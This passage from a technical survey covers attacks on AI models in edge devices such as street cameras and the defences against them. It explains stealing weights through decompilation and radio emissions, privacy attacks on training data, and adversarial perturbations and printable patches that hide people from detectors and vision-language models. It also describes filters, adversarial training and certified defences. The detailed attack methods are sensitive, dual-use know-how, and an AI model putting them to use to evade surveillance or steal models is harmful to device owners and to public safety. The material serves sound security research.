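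Sun and colleagues warned 12 major vendors and received five replies. Two of the five said they lacked a practical way to protect their models, and one was waiting for hardware that could encrypt the models securely.

### Rebuilding a model from compiled code

Some developers remove the model file by compiling the network into the app's machine code. Xiaomi's MACE software, for example, can convert a model into C++ code before compilation. The program must still contain the weights and perform each layer's arithmetic. A decompiler such as NeuroDeX analyses the machine code to identify these operations and rebuild the network.

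The attacker needs the program file and considerable skill, but no laboratory, so compilation makes theft harder but does not prevent it. Sun and colleagues add that a thief can reuse a model even if its structure is hidden. The same applies to compiled code that a thief can run unmodified.

### Timing and memory traffic

Side channels can reveal a network's architecture, meaning the type, size and order of its layers, even when its weights stay hidden. In a cache-timing attack, a malicious program on the same processor (A2) measures how quickly it can read pieces of shared code. A fast read means the processor recently used that piece, perhaps because the target network was running a particular kind of layer.

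Nayan and colleagues describe several such attacks. DeepRecon reconstructs the sequence of layers, and Cache Telepathy also finds details such as the number of neurons in a layer. Both need memory that the attacker's program shares with the target's, while a later attack, GANRED, does not. Leaky DNN runs a spy program on the same graphics processor and measures the delays when the chip switches between programs. It uses these delays to infer the network's operations and layer settings. None of these attacks recovers the weights.

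An attacker who holds the device (A3) can instead record the traffic between a chip and its memory. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) did this for an Nvidia graphics processor in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*. Their method uses the addresses and timing of the traffic but not its contents, so it works even if the data is encrypted. They misidentified about 30 percent of operations when they judged each one separately. They then borrowed a technique from speech recognition, which interprets an unclear word using the words around it. The neighbouring operations helped to identify the doubtful ones because designers combine layers in familiar patterns.

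Nayan and colleagues reproduced these results on the original test models, but the attack failed on models from real apps because the log files were incompatible. They also doubt that cache attacks are practical, since the spy program has to run alongside the target and store or transmit its measurements unnoticed. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combines timing with radio emissions to tell architectures apart, which avoids this problem.

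### Reading the weights from radio emissions

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered actual weights from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards. A chip can't multiply all the weights and inputs of a layer at once, so it builds up a running total:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

If the attacker knows the input xⱼ and the previous total sⱼ₋₁, only the weight wⱼ is unknown. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values. For each value, the attacker calculates the new total and counts the ones in its binary form, because the chip's emissions vary slightly with that count. The attacker then compares these counts with the emissions measured over many runs. The correct weight gives the best match, and its total becomes the previous total for the next step.

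The researchers opened the boards, removed the heatsinks and placed a small probe near the chip. They knew the network's architecture and had practised on identical boards. The target was EfficientNet, a common image classifier, with random rather than trained weights.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Time to collect measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
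| Runs measured, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Numbers recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The whole network has millions of weights. Extracting a million of them at six minutes each would take about 11 years on one machine, or four days on a thousand machines. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the resources for a full extraction, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

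The weights in deeper layers of the 8-bit network are harder to recover because the Orin Nano adds four products to the total in one step. The attacker must guess four weights together, which gives 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Inputs that set three of the four products to zero would let the attacker guess one weight at a time. This worked in a test on a single layer by itself, but the researchers have not shown that it works deep inside a network.

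Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. A city can hardly do that for a camera on a lamp post. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) concludes from the attack that even commercial platforms with closed software are vulnerable.

There is less evidence on Google's Edge TPU. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes a way to protect that chip against side-channel attacks. It cites TPUXtract (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), an attack framework that extracts a network's hyperparameters, such as layer sizes, but does not target its weights.

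### Hiding the signal

Masking splits every sensitive number into random parts. A weight of 0.34 might become 5.81 and -5.47 in one run and a different pair in the next, so measuring either part alone reveals nothing about the weight. The protection must cover every operation on the data, including memory transfers. Oesch and colleagues cite an overhead of 4.7 to 5.4 times for one set of masked designs, measured as chip area multiplied by delay. The chip could be about five times larger at the same speed or five times slower at the same size, and a small sensor can rarely accommodate either.

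Shuffling the order of the multiplications adds less overhead, but researchers have recovered the shuffled order from the same kind of measurements. Horvath and colleagues suggest starting each running total from the layer's bias, a stored number that the chip normally adds at the end. For 16-bit numbers, an attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which squares the number of possibilities. The method does not suit the 8-bit software they tested, which stores its biases in a different format.

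Oesch and colleagues discuss a way to keep changing the weights without changing the answers. In the two-layer network h = max(0, Wx + b), z = Vh + c, a device can double the weights and bias that feed one neuron, which doubles the neuron's output. Halving the weights that lead out of the neuron cancels the change. The device can also reorder the neurons. In general:

W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

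P reorders the neurons and D multiplies each by a positive number. If the device chose a new P and D each time it started, an attacker could not combine measurements from before and after a restart. But the Orin Nano attack needed only one day of measurements, and a camera may run for months without restarting. Rounding in a quantized network can also prevent P and D from cancelling exactly.

All these methods are meant to stop attackers who measure a device from outside its chips (A3). Oesch and colleagues rate masking and hiding as effective against only some of these attackers, and do not rely on either method against a laboratory that can probe the circuits directly (A4).

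### What a thief gains

The simplest use of a stolen model is to sell it or run it without paying. Sun and colleagues report that Face++, a supplier of face recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline. They estimate that developing a comparable model would cost about $772,000, nearly all of it a year's pay for five engineers. They also found 60 cases of apps from different companies using the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies.

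For a city, the greater danger is that the thief can use the stolen model to prepare white-box attacks on the rest of the fleet. Street cameras do come off their poles, as a Flock camera did in a case described later. Even partial knowledge of the model helps an attacker. Hu and colleagues built imitations of a network and used them to alter pictures so that the original would give a particular wrong answer. The attack succeeded in 14.6 to 25.5 percent of attempts when the researchers did not know the network's architecture, and in 75.9 percent when they had extracted the architecture.

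Sun and colleagues found the same model for liveness detection, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person, in 81 phone apps. An attacker could study the model in the least protected app and use what they learned to attack the others. Giving each device a different model might help, but it would make updates and testing more expensive.

Research on defences has focused on the theft itself and neglected this later use. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025. Half of the defences were against theft of intellectual property. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but the review found no papers on defending against them.

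### Training data and the privacy claim

A model can also reveal information about the people whose data it was trained on. In membership inference, the attacker has a record, such as a medical scan, and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Models often assign higher confidence to their predictions on examples they were trained on, so high confidence suggests that the record was included. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, learning that somebody's scan was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

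*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) explains why a model on a device is more exposed to this attack. A cloud service returns only answers, perhaps with confidence scores. Someone who has the model can also examine its gradients and the intermediate results in every layer. The last layers reveal the most about membership, because early layers detect general features such as colours, while later ones respond to details specific to the task.

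In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. The attacker starts with an arbitrary picture and adjusts it until the model identifies it as a certain person with high confidence. The result may resemble that person's face, or only a blurred average of the training photographs. A network that recognises individuals is a more obvious target than one that counts lorries, which contains little personal information.

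Local processing therefore protects the privacy of people in front of the camera, as long as the device doesn't store or share the pictures. But it can weaken privacy for the people in the training data by giving strangers access to the model. The two groups can overlap, as in the Bengaluru design, where local images help to train the detector that every board receives.

Someone who can measure a device's emissions may be able to recover even the pictures that stay on it. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (2024) covers attacks that recover a network's inputs as well as the network itself. It also reports practical limits, confirmed in experiments on a commercial AI chip. For most cameras, stealing the stored footage or the password would be easier.

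### Trusted execution environments and split models

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that the rest of the system cannot read or change. It can hold the key to an encrypted model and decrypt the weights where the operating system cannot reach them. This removes the weakness that Sun and colleagues exploited. The manufacturer can also withhold the key until the device proves that it is running approved software.

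The main difficulty with TEEs is their limited memory. Mo and colleagues report that a TEE on an edge device has about 16 megabytes available, too little for the earlier example's network of 25 million weights, even at 8 bits per weight. TEEs also have trouble using the graphics processor. In Sun and colleagues' study, 54 percent of the apps with models relied on it.

DarkneTZ therefore splits the network. The ordinary part of the processor runs the early layers and passes their result to the TEE. The TEE decrypts the remaining layers with its own key, runs them and returns only the final answer. Mo and colleagues tested this on a development board similar to common edge devices, using eight image classifiers. Hiding just the last layer in the TEE reduced membership inference to random guessing, without changing the classifiers' accuracy, and added 3 percent overhead. Filling the TEE's memory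 with layers added up to 10 percent.

This protects the training data better than it protects the model, because anyone who controls the operating system can still read the early layers. Oesch and colleagues cite a further objection from a later project, TEESlice. Companies often adapt a public model instead of training one from scratch. An attacker with the same public model can use it to make up for the hidden layers, so hiding a few layers may protect much less than it seems to. TEESlice instead separates the public part from the private part before training and keeps the private part in the TEE. So the best place to split a network depends on what the attacker can already download.

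Other designs run the heavy multiplications on an ordinary chip. Slalom checks the chip's calculations and can hide the inputs from it, but the chip still receives the weights undisguised. ShadowNet disguises the weights before sending them to the chip. Nayan and colleagues reproduced its results on the models from the original paper, but preparing a model took a lot of manual work, and they could not test ShadowNet on models from real apps.

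A TEE mainly protects against attackers who control the software (A2), and it can fail. Two attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, broke specific TEEs by misusing the processor's power-management controls to cause errors in its calculations. An attacker who holds the device (A3) may also be able to work out the weights by measuring its power use or radio emissions, because isolating a calculation does not hide these signals.

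### Models tied to one device, and watermarks

A manufacturer can make a copied model useless on other hardware. In a scheme called HPNN, the network gives correct answers only on a chip that holds a secret key. MMGuard, designed for phone apps, adds an extra input to the network, and the network works properly only if the app supplies a secret value there.

Neither scheme prevents a thief from using the model's answers to imitate it (A1), because the original device still answers correctly. Oesch and colleagues also cite a 2024 attack on locked networks that recovered information about the key from the network's architecture, its locked weights and the scores it returned, without reading the key from the chip.

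Watermarks help an owner prove a theft afterwards. The owner can embed a pattern in the weights, or train the model to produce unusual outputs for a few secret inputs. THEMIS adds watermarks to models that are already on devices, but it first has to extract them from their apps, much as a thief would. A mark shared by every copy identifies only the manufacturer, so the owner needs a different mark on each device to trace a stolen model to a particular camera.

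A thief can try to remove a mark by retraining, pruning or distilling the model, or by comparing copies from several captured devices (A3) to find the differences. Even a mark that survives is useless if the thief runs the model in private, because the owner has nothing to test.

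## How can an altered object or image fool a model?

An attacker who has a model's weights can alter image files so that the model misreads them nearly every time, while an attacker without the weights succeeds less reliably. A printed pattern shown to a camera works even less often, and its effect depends on the angle, distance, light and model.

Research on fooling models is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work in the mid-2000s on spam filters, which spammers could evade with simple changes of wording. In 2014, researchers showed that leading image networks also gave wrong answers when images were changed too slightly for people to notice.

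### The basic attack

A white-box attack leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels in whichever direction increases the error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest version:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and the loss is the measure of error used in training. The gradient is positive for a pixel if brightening it would increase the loss, and negative if darkening it would. Only the gradient's sign is used, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount, ε. Suppose three pixels have brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gradients of 0.3, -2.0 and 0.01. With ε = 0.01, the brightness values become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.81.

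Such tiny changes matter because there are so many of them. Take a model that computes a single linear score:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and every weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. To raise the score, the attacker brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each of the others by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so all 10,000 add 1.0. If the model had preferred "bus" to "lorry" by 0.6, that is enough to reverse the answer. With four times as many pixels, the same change per pixel would shift the score by 4.0.

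Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. In this example, it would typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of the attack's effect. A model can therefore handle a grainy picture well and still fail on an adversarial example that looks cleaner.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. The method altered the images by a quarter of the brightness range, which is a large change, but people could still read the digits. In their example with GoogLeNet, a much larger network that classifies photographs, a change about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file altered the network's answer.

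They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, finding that a network's response bends more often along the direction of the attack than along a random one, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. The sum above shows why having many inputs helps an attacker, but it does not fully explain why real networks fail.

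### Repeating the attack in small steps

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a picture, so one large step can overshoot. The iterative attack takes a small step, recomputes the gradient, and steps again:

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = clip(xₜ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at xₜ))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the clip operation brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Huckelberry and colleagues ran on their imitation model, works this way and often starts from a random point near the picture. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), it has become the standard test for defences.

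Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many such attacks on 1,000 photographs, with changes of at most 16/255, or about 6 percent of the brightness range. They used ResNet-50 to compute every altered picture, then tested the pictures on other networks, including MobileNet-v2, a compact network, and ViT, a vision transformer with a very different structure. The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that each network misclassified.

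| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 48.2 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 33.6 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 53.4 | 14.5 |
| GRA, a later gradient method | 97.5 | 83.5 | 46.3 |

A ten-step attack almost always fools the network it was computed on, but it transfers to other networks less well than a one-step attack, probably because the repeated steps exploit details peculiar to ResNet-50. Adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, steadies the search and helps the attack transfer. Even the best attack in the table fooled the vision transformer less than half the time. An attacker who has stolen the exact model's weights therefore has a large advantage over one who has to guess which model a camera runs.

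### Attacking without the weights

An attacker who can see a model's confidence scores can estimate the gradient as ZOO does, by making each pixel slightly brighter and then slightly darker:

gradient for pixel i ≈ (loss when brighter by h - loss when darker by h) / 2h

Estimating one complete gradient for a picture of 10,000 pixels takes 20,000 queries, so practical attacks use methods that need fewer. *Square Attack* (2019) uses no gradients. It changes square areas of the picture at random and keeps a change only if the scores move in the desired direction. In a test on 1,000 photographs and three classifiers, it fooled two of the classifiers on every picture, and the closest competing attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times as many queries.

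Some devices return only a label. As *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) explains, most attacks on these devices begin by finding the boundary between a right and a wrong answer. The attacker can blend the original image with one the model already gets wrong, halving the interval between the two each time, until the answer is about to change. The attacker then moves along this boundary towards the original, looking for a smaller alteration that still produces a wrong answer.

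*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports success rates above 95 percent on six classifiers, typically with only one to three queries per picture and under the same limit of 16/255. But passers-by cannot query a traffic camera, so they still have to rely on transfer.

### What changes in front of a lens

An adversarial patch changes only one area of the camera's picture, but the colours there can change as much as the attacker likes. This suits an attacker in the street, who cannot adjust every pixel. A person detector proposes many boxes, gives each a confidence score, and discards those below a threshold such as 0.5. The attacker usually aims to lower these scores. If the patch pushes every box around a person below the threshold, the detector does not report that person.

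The pattern also has to survive printing and viewing. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes the common remedies. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, so the attacker penalises colours outside the printer's range. A second penalty discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which printers and cameras reproduce poorly. A faraway patch also loses fine detail, because it covers fewer pixels and the camera blends the details. Bagley and colleagues therefore built their patches from larger areas of uniform colour.

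Angle and light vary from one moment to the next, so no single calculation covers them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by averaging over random transformations. They called the method expectation over transformation:

maximise the average over t of [log P(target | t(x′)) - λ × d(t(x′), t(x))]

Each t is a random combination of rotation, distance, brightness, camera noise and similar effects. P is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's chosen answer, d measures how different the object looks from the original, and λ sets how much that difference matters. At every step, the program draws a new batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and uses the average to update the pattern. A change that works from only one angle contributes little to the average, so the pattern ends up with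 features that work from most angles. A patch does not need to look like anything in particular, so the attacker can replace d with the two printing penalties.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to fool an image classifier and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier called it a rifle in 82 photographs and gave some other wrong answer in 16. It also classified a printed baseball as an espresso, as intended, in 59 photographs and recognised it correctly in 10. The researchers had the classifier's weights. They also found that a pattern generally has to be more visible to work under a wider range of conditions, such as from more angles.

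The same method applies to altered road signs and to glasses that mislead face recognition, both covered in later sections. The mathematics is also the same for altered heart signals, which are made up of voltage readings instead of pixels.

### A printed garment under a surveillance camera

A July 2026 study comes close to the conditions of a city camera. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) printed a pattern on clothing and filmed the wearers at distances of 5 to 30 metres with a Hikvision surveillance camera, mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. They trained the pattern on simulated moving bodies, with an extra loss term that rewards long unbroken runs of missed detections.

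The detector, a small version of YOLOv5, missed the wearer in 392 of 525 pictures, or about 75 percent. Its average confidence score for a person fell from 84 to 39 percent. It found people in ordinary clothing in every frame, but it found wearers in only 9 percent of frames when they stood still, 16 percent when they ran and 36 percent when they walked. Moving arms hide parts of the pattern and reveal more of the body. With a more natural-looking pattern from earlier work, the detector still made between 73 and 89 percent of its detections, so a garment that people notice less also hides its wearer less well from the detector.

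A camera that films 25 frames per second has many chances to detect a pedestrian wearing an altered item, even if it recognises them in only a third of the frames. In a simulated street crossing with an older detector, the longest run of missed frames was typically about 11, which is less than half a second at that rate. A system that raises an alarm after a single detection would probably still notice the wearer.

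A system that follows people is easier to disrupt. With the tracking program DeepSort, the longest gap grew from 10 to 74 frames, or about three seconds at 25 frames per second. That is long enough for the program to lose a person and assign them a new number. SiamRPN++, which tracks a person's appearance without using the detector, was almost unaffected.

The attackers had the detector's weights. In simulation, patterns trained on YOLOv2 were much less effective against newer models. YOLOv8n still detected 64 percent of the wearers, YOLOv10n 67 percent and YOLOv12n 92 percent. The paper gives conflicting figures for Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different structure. One comparison gives a success rate of 79 percent for a pattern trained on YOLOv2, while another gives 4 to 30 percent for patterns trained on YOLO models.

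Other physical tests are smaller or done closer to the camera. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success rates for a patch 24 centimetres square, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. However, the camera was at most 1.5 metres away, much closer than a camera on a lamp post would be. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) shows a patch for bottles in four photographs taken from 40 to 54 centimetres away. YOLOv5 labelled the bottle a chair in one and a monitor in another. In the other two, it still detected a bottle but drew the box in the wrong place.

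### Small vision-language models

A vision-language model can also locate an object, such as a person, by writing the coordinates of a box around it. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested five such models with 1.3 to 3.1 billion weights alongside six object detectors. They trained a separate patch against each model, with full access to its weights, and digitally inserted the patches into photographs. They did not print the patches, so the results show how vulnerable the models are to a white-box attack on image files.

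Any patch hides part of the body, which alone could make the model miss the person. The researchers therefore covered the same area with plain grey first and counted only the pictures in which the model still found the person. They then sorted the failures by what the model produced. The table shows the results for eight of the eleven models, as percentages of the counted pictures.

| Model | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
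|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| GDINO-Base (detector) | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| YOLO-World (detector) | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |

InternVL3 and PaliGemma write a special token before a box's coordinates. The patch makes that token unlikely, and without the token there is no box. The last three models in the table write coordinates as ordinary text, so they nearly always produce a well-formed box, and the attack can only move it.

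Their low failure rates depend on how the researchers measured them. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. When Liang and colleagues required 90 percent, Qwen3-VL failed on 95.6 percent of the pictures. Failure rates also depended on the wording of the request. With the same patch, MiniCPM failed on 9 percent of the pictures with one wording and 43 percent with another, so a different prompt could easily change its rank as the most robust model in the test.

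On street pictures taken from a moving car, InternVL3's usual failure changed from drawing no box to drawing one in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues consider this more dangerous, because a later program can notice a missing box but not a misplaced one. That holds for a robot that expects to find a particular person. For a street camera, though, no box is the normal result when the street is empty, so a missing box would not raise suspicion either.

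### Inputs that slow a model or drain a battery

An attacker may want to delay the answer instead of changing it. Many networks save work on easy inputs. A multi-exit network, for example, can answer after a few layers if its confidence is already high. An attacker can use the same gradient methods as before to compute a small alteration that keeps confidence low at every early exit, so the network runs all its layers. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth*, removed 90 to 100 percent of the savings from early exits this way. When a device ran the first layers and a cloud server ran the rest, the attack made answers take 1.5 to 5 times as long.

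In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that maximise a model's energy use. The inputs they found increased it by a factor of 10 to 200. The effects were by far the largest on language models, because some texts make these models process or write many more tokens. If a sensor used nearly all its energy on inference, a tenfold increase would shorten a 30-day battery life to three days. The attack has less effect on an ordinary image classifier, which performs almost the same arithmetic for every picture.

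Some chips skip multiplications by zero, which an attacker can also exploit. Yujin Huang, Xin Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, describe an attack on phone models that tampers with the training data so that fewer values inside the network are zero. The model remains accurate but takes longer and uses more energy. The attack may have no effect on chips that don't skip zeros, so its results could vary across a fleet with different chips.

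### Attacks on models in real apps

Phone apps provide the best evidence on commercial models, because anyone can install one and study it. Yujin Huang and colleagues describe Smart App Attack, which succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. The developers of all 53 had used transfer learning, adapting a public model instead of training one from scratch. The researchers identified the public model behind an app, built a similar model from it, and computed adversarial examples on their own version. The 72 percent success rate therefore applies only to apps adapted from a known public model.

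Another attack works without knowing which earlier model the app's model was built from. Cao and colleagues recorded an app's answers to chosen pictures, trained an imitation model on them, and used adversarial examples made against the imitation to attack the app. Tsiatsikas and colleagues put the attack's average success rate at 66.6 percent across ten apps. This rate can't show which attack is stronger, because the earlier figure of 38 of 53 is a count of apps.

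In both cases, an attack counted as successful if the app's model gave a wrong answer to an altered picture, even if nobody stole money or harmed a user. The attackers also ran the apps on devices they controlled. Yujin Huang and colleagues point out that a phone's owner normally decides what its camera captures, which makes it hard to get an altered picture into somebody else's app. A street camera lacks this protection because any passer-by can put something in front of it.

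### Image files, controlled tests and deployed products

The evidence that altered image files can fool a model is overwhelming when the attacker has the model's weights and mixed when the attacker doesn't. Bagley and colleagues found that patches can lose much of their effect when filmed by a real camera. Their patches, trained on YOLOv2, cut the average precision of a small YOLOv5 model from 100 to between 27 and 44 percent when inserted into image files. They then displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, 2 to 9 metres from the camera. The effect on YOLOv2 was erratic and generally faded with distance, and the effect on the other models was too weak to report.

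Controlled physical tests show that a pattern can hide a person from a known detector in many frames. Huang and colleagues' garment is strong evidence of this because they filmed it with a real surveillance camera at realistic heights. But they ran the footage through publicly available detectors, and a city may use a different model, combine several frames, or have a second camera filming from another side.

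The app studies show that commercial models in deployed products share the weakness, but not that someone in the street can exploit it. None of the patch experiments described here tested a city's working camera system from the lens to the control room.

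## Which defences against altered inputs can a small device afford?

A small device can most easily use a defence that does most of its computation before installation. A camera filming at 30 frames per second has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If one pass through the model takes 10 milliseconds, there is time for only three passes, and a defence that averages the model's outputs for 100 noisy copies of the picture takes a full second. A computer shared by several cameras may have no spare capacity. The smaller Jetson boards in the Bengaluru test take about 5 milliseconds per frame and are fully occupied with eight cameras, so a defence that doubled the computation per frame would halve the number of cameras each board could handle.

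### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered pictures, with their correct labels, to the training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after an attacker has altered every picture:

minimise over the weights: the average over all examples of [maximum over δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, and δ an alteration that changes no pixel by more than ε. The maximum inside the brackets is an attack, which the training program usually approximates with PGD. The program attacks the current network, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures, and repeats.

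If the attack takes ten steps, each training step needs eleven gradients instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. The finished network is no larger than before and runs no slower on the device. However, it usually becomes somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures, because it can no longer rely on fine details that a small alteration could change.

Small networks also tend to gain less from adversarial training than large ones. In *EI-MTD*, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) got around this by training a large network, ResNet-101, on altered pictures in a data centre and distilling it into networks small enough for a Raspberry Pi with one gigabyte of memory. On altered pictures, the small networks were about 33 percentage points more accurate than ordinarily trained ones. They were also slightly more accurate on clean pictures, which is unusual for this kind of training.

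Training on altered inputs mainly protects against the kind of alteration used in training. A network trained on faint changes to every pixel may still fail on a patch that changes a few pixels completely. Developers can train on patches too, but that takes more computation.

Adversarial training can also help against inputs that slow a device down. Some of these attacks make a detector propose hundreds of false boxes, which the software has to sort through. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a detector on a Jetson Orin NX ran at only 13 frames per second under attack. Adversarial training raised this to 43, which is fast enough for live video.

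### Filtering the picture

An input filter tries to remove the alteration before the picture reaches the model. It needs no retraining, so a city could add one to cameras it already owns. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, published in January, designed such a filter for edge devices. It works in three steps:

1. The filter cuts the picture into overlapping squares, typically 50 pixels wide.
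2. It measures how strongly the pixel values in each square depend on those in the neighbouring squares. Patches produce unusual values, and the filter selects the most unusual 1 percent of squares.
3. It simplifies the selected squares, keeping 85 to 90 percent of their information, and puts them back into the picture.

The filter runs on the main processor while the graphics processor runs the model. The table shows the time per picture.

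| Device | ResNet-50 classifier alone | Filter for classification | Filter for person detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with graphics card | 18 ms | 74 ms | 326 ms |
| Jetson Orin | 61 ms | 204 ms | 782 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 72 ms | 318 ms | 1,384 ms |

On the Orin Nano, a patch reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 79 to 3 percent, and the filter brought it back to 66 percent. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 84 percent to almost zero and recovered to 78 percent. In the person detection test, the score rose from 14 to 93 percent on one collection of pictures and from 17 to 100 percent on another. The 14 and 93 percent correspond to 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test on the first collection may have been very small.

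Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that the filter causes minimal loss of accuracy on clean pictures, but their tables give accuracy on clean pictures only without the filter, so the loss is unknown. There may be some, because the filter always selects the most unusual squares and so alters clean pictures too.

The filter is also too slow to run on every frame. Processing several pictures at once helps, but even if the Orin Nano could filter four in parallel without slowing down, it would handle only about three detection pictures per second. A street camera could instead filter one frame in 42. That may be enough to notice a pedestrian with a printed pattern, but a car at 50 km/h moves 19 metres between checks.

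Other filters are slower still. Jedi, which looks for areas with an unusual amount of detail, took 1.1 seconds per picture in the same comparison, against 0.3 for PatchBlock. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* also describes a filter, PDM-Pure, that removed the false boxes in four slowdown attacks, reducing the total from between 152 and 300 to 5, the same number as on a clean picture. But PDM-Pure is a diffusion model, a type of image generator that normally needs far more computation than the small detector it protects.

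### Certified defences against small changes

A certified defence proves that no alteration within a stated limit can change the model's answer. The proof holds however much the attacker knows, but it does not show that the original answer was right.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer. A small alteration changes the vote only slightly, so a clear majority survives it. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, give the limit as:

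R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that would give the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ converts this share into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations. R is the limit on the total alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

Suppose σ is 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the model gives the same answer for all 100 noisy copies. The true share is then at least 93.3 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence, and R is 0.25 × 1.50 = 0.375. If the model gives the same answer for all of 10,000 copies, R rises to 0.80, so a hundred times as much computation roughly doubles the limit.

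Even 0.80 is a small alteration. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, and changing each by 0.002, about half the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, reaches that limit. The attacks in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which changed values by up to 16/255, could reach 24 on the same scale. A 16-by-16-pixel patch that changes each of its values by half the brightness range reaches about 14. This guarantee therefore offers no useful protection against patches.

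Lin and colleagues report that the method usually needs 10,000 to 100,000 passes per picture, or 100 seconds to 17 minutes at 10 milliseconds per pass. According to *RRISE* (2026), the 2019 work that established the method needed about 110 seconds per picture on a desktop graphics card. Newer versions need fewer passes, but *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still reports hundreds or thousands. The model also has to be trained on noisy pictures to give stable answers, which can lower its accuracy on clean ones.

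Lin and colleagues avoid most of the passes by running the model once, estimating how noise would change its scores, and sampling from the estimated scores instead of from noisy pictures. This was up to 494 times faster on a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4. At that rate, 100 seconds would shrink to 0.2 seconds, which is still the length of six frames. The method treats most of the network as linear near the picture, so the certificate is only as reliable as that approximation.

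### Masks against patches

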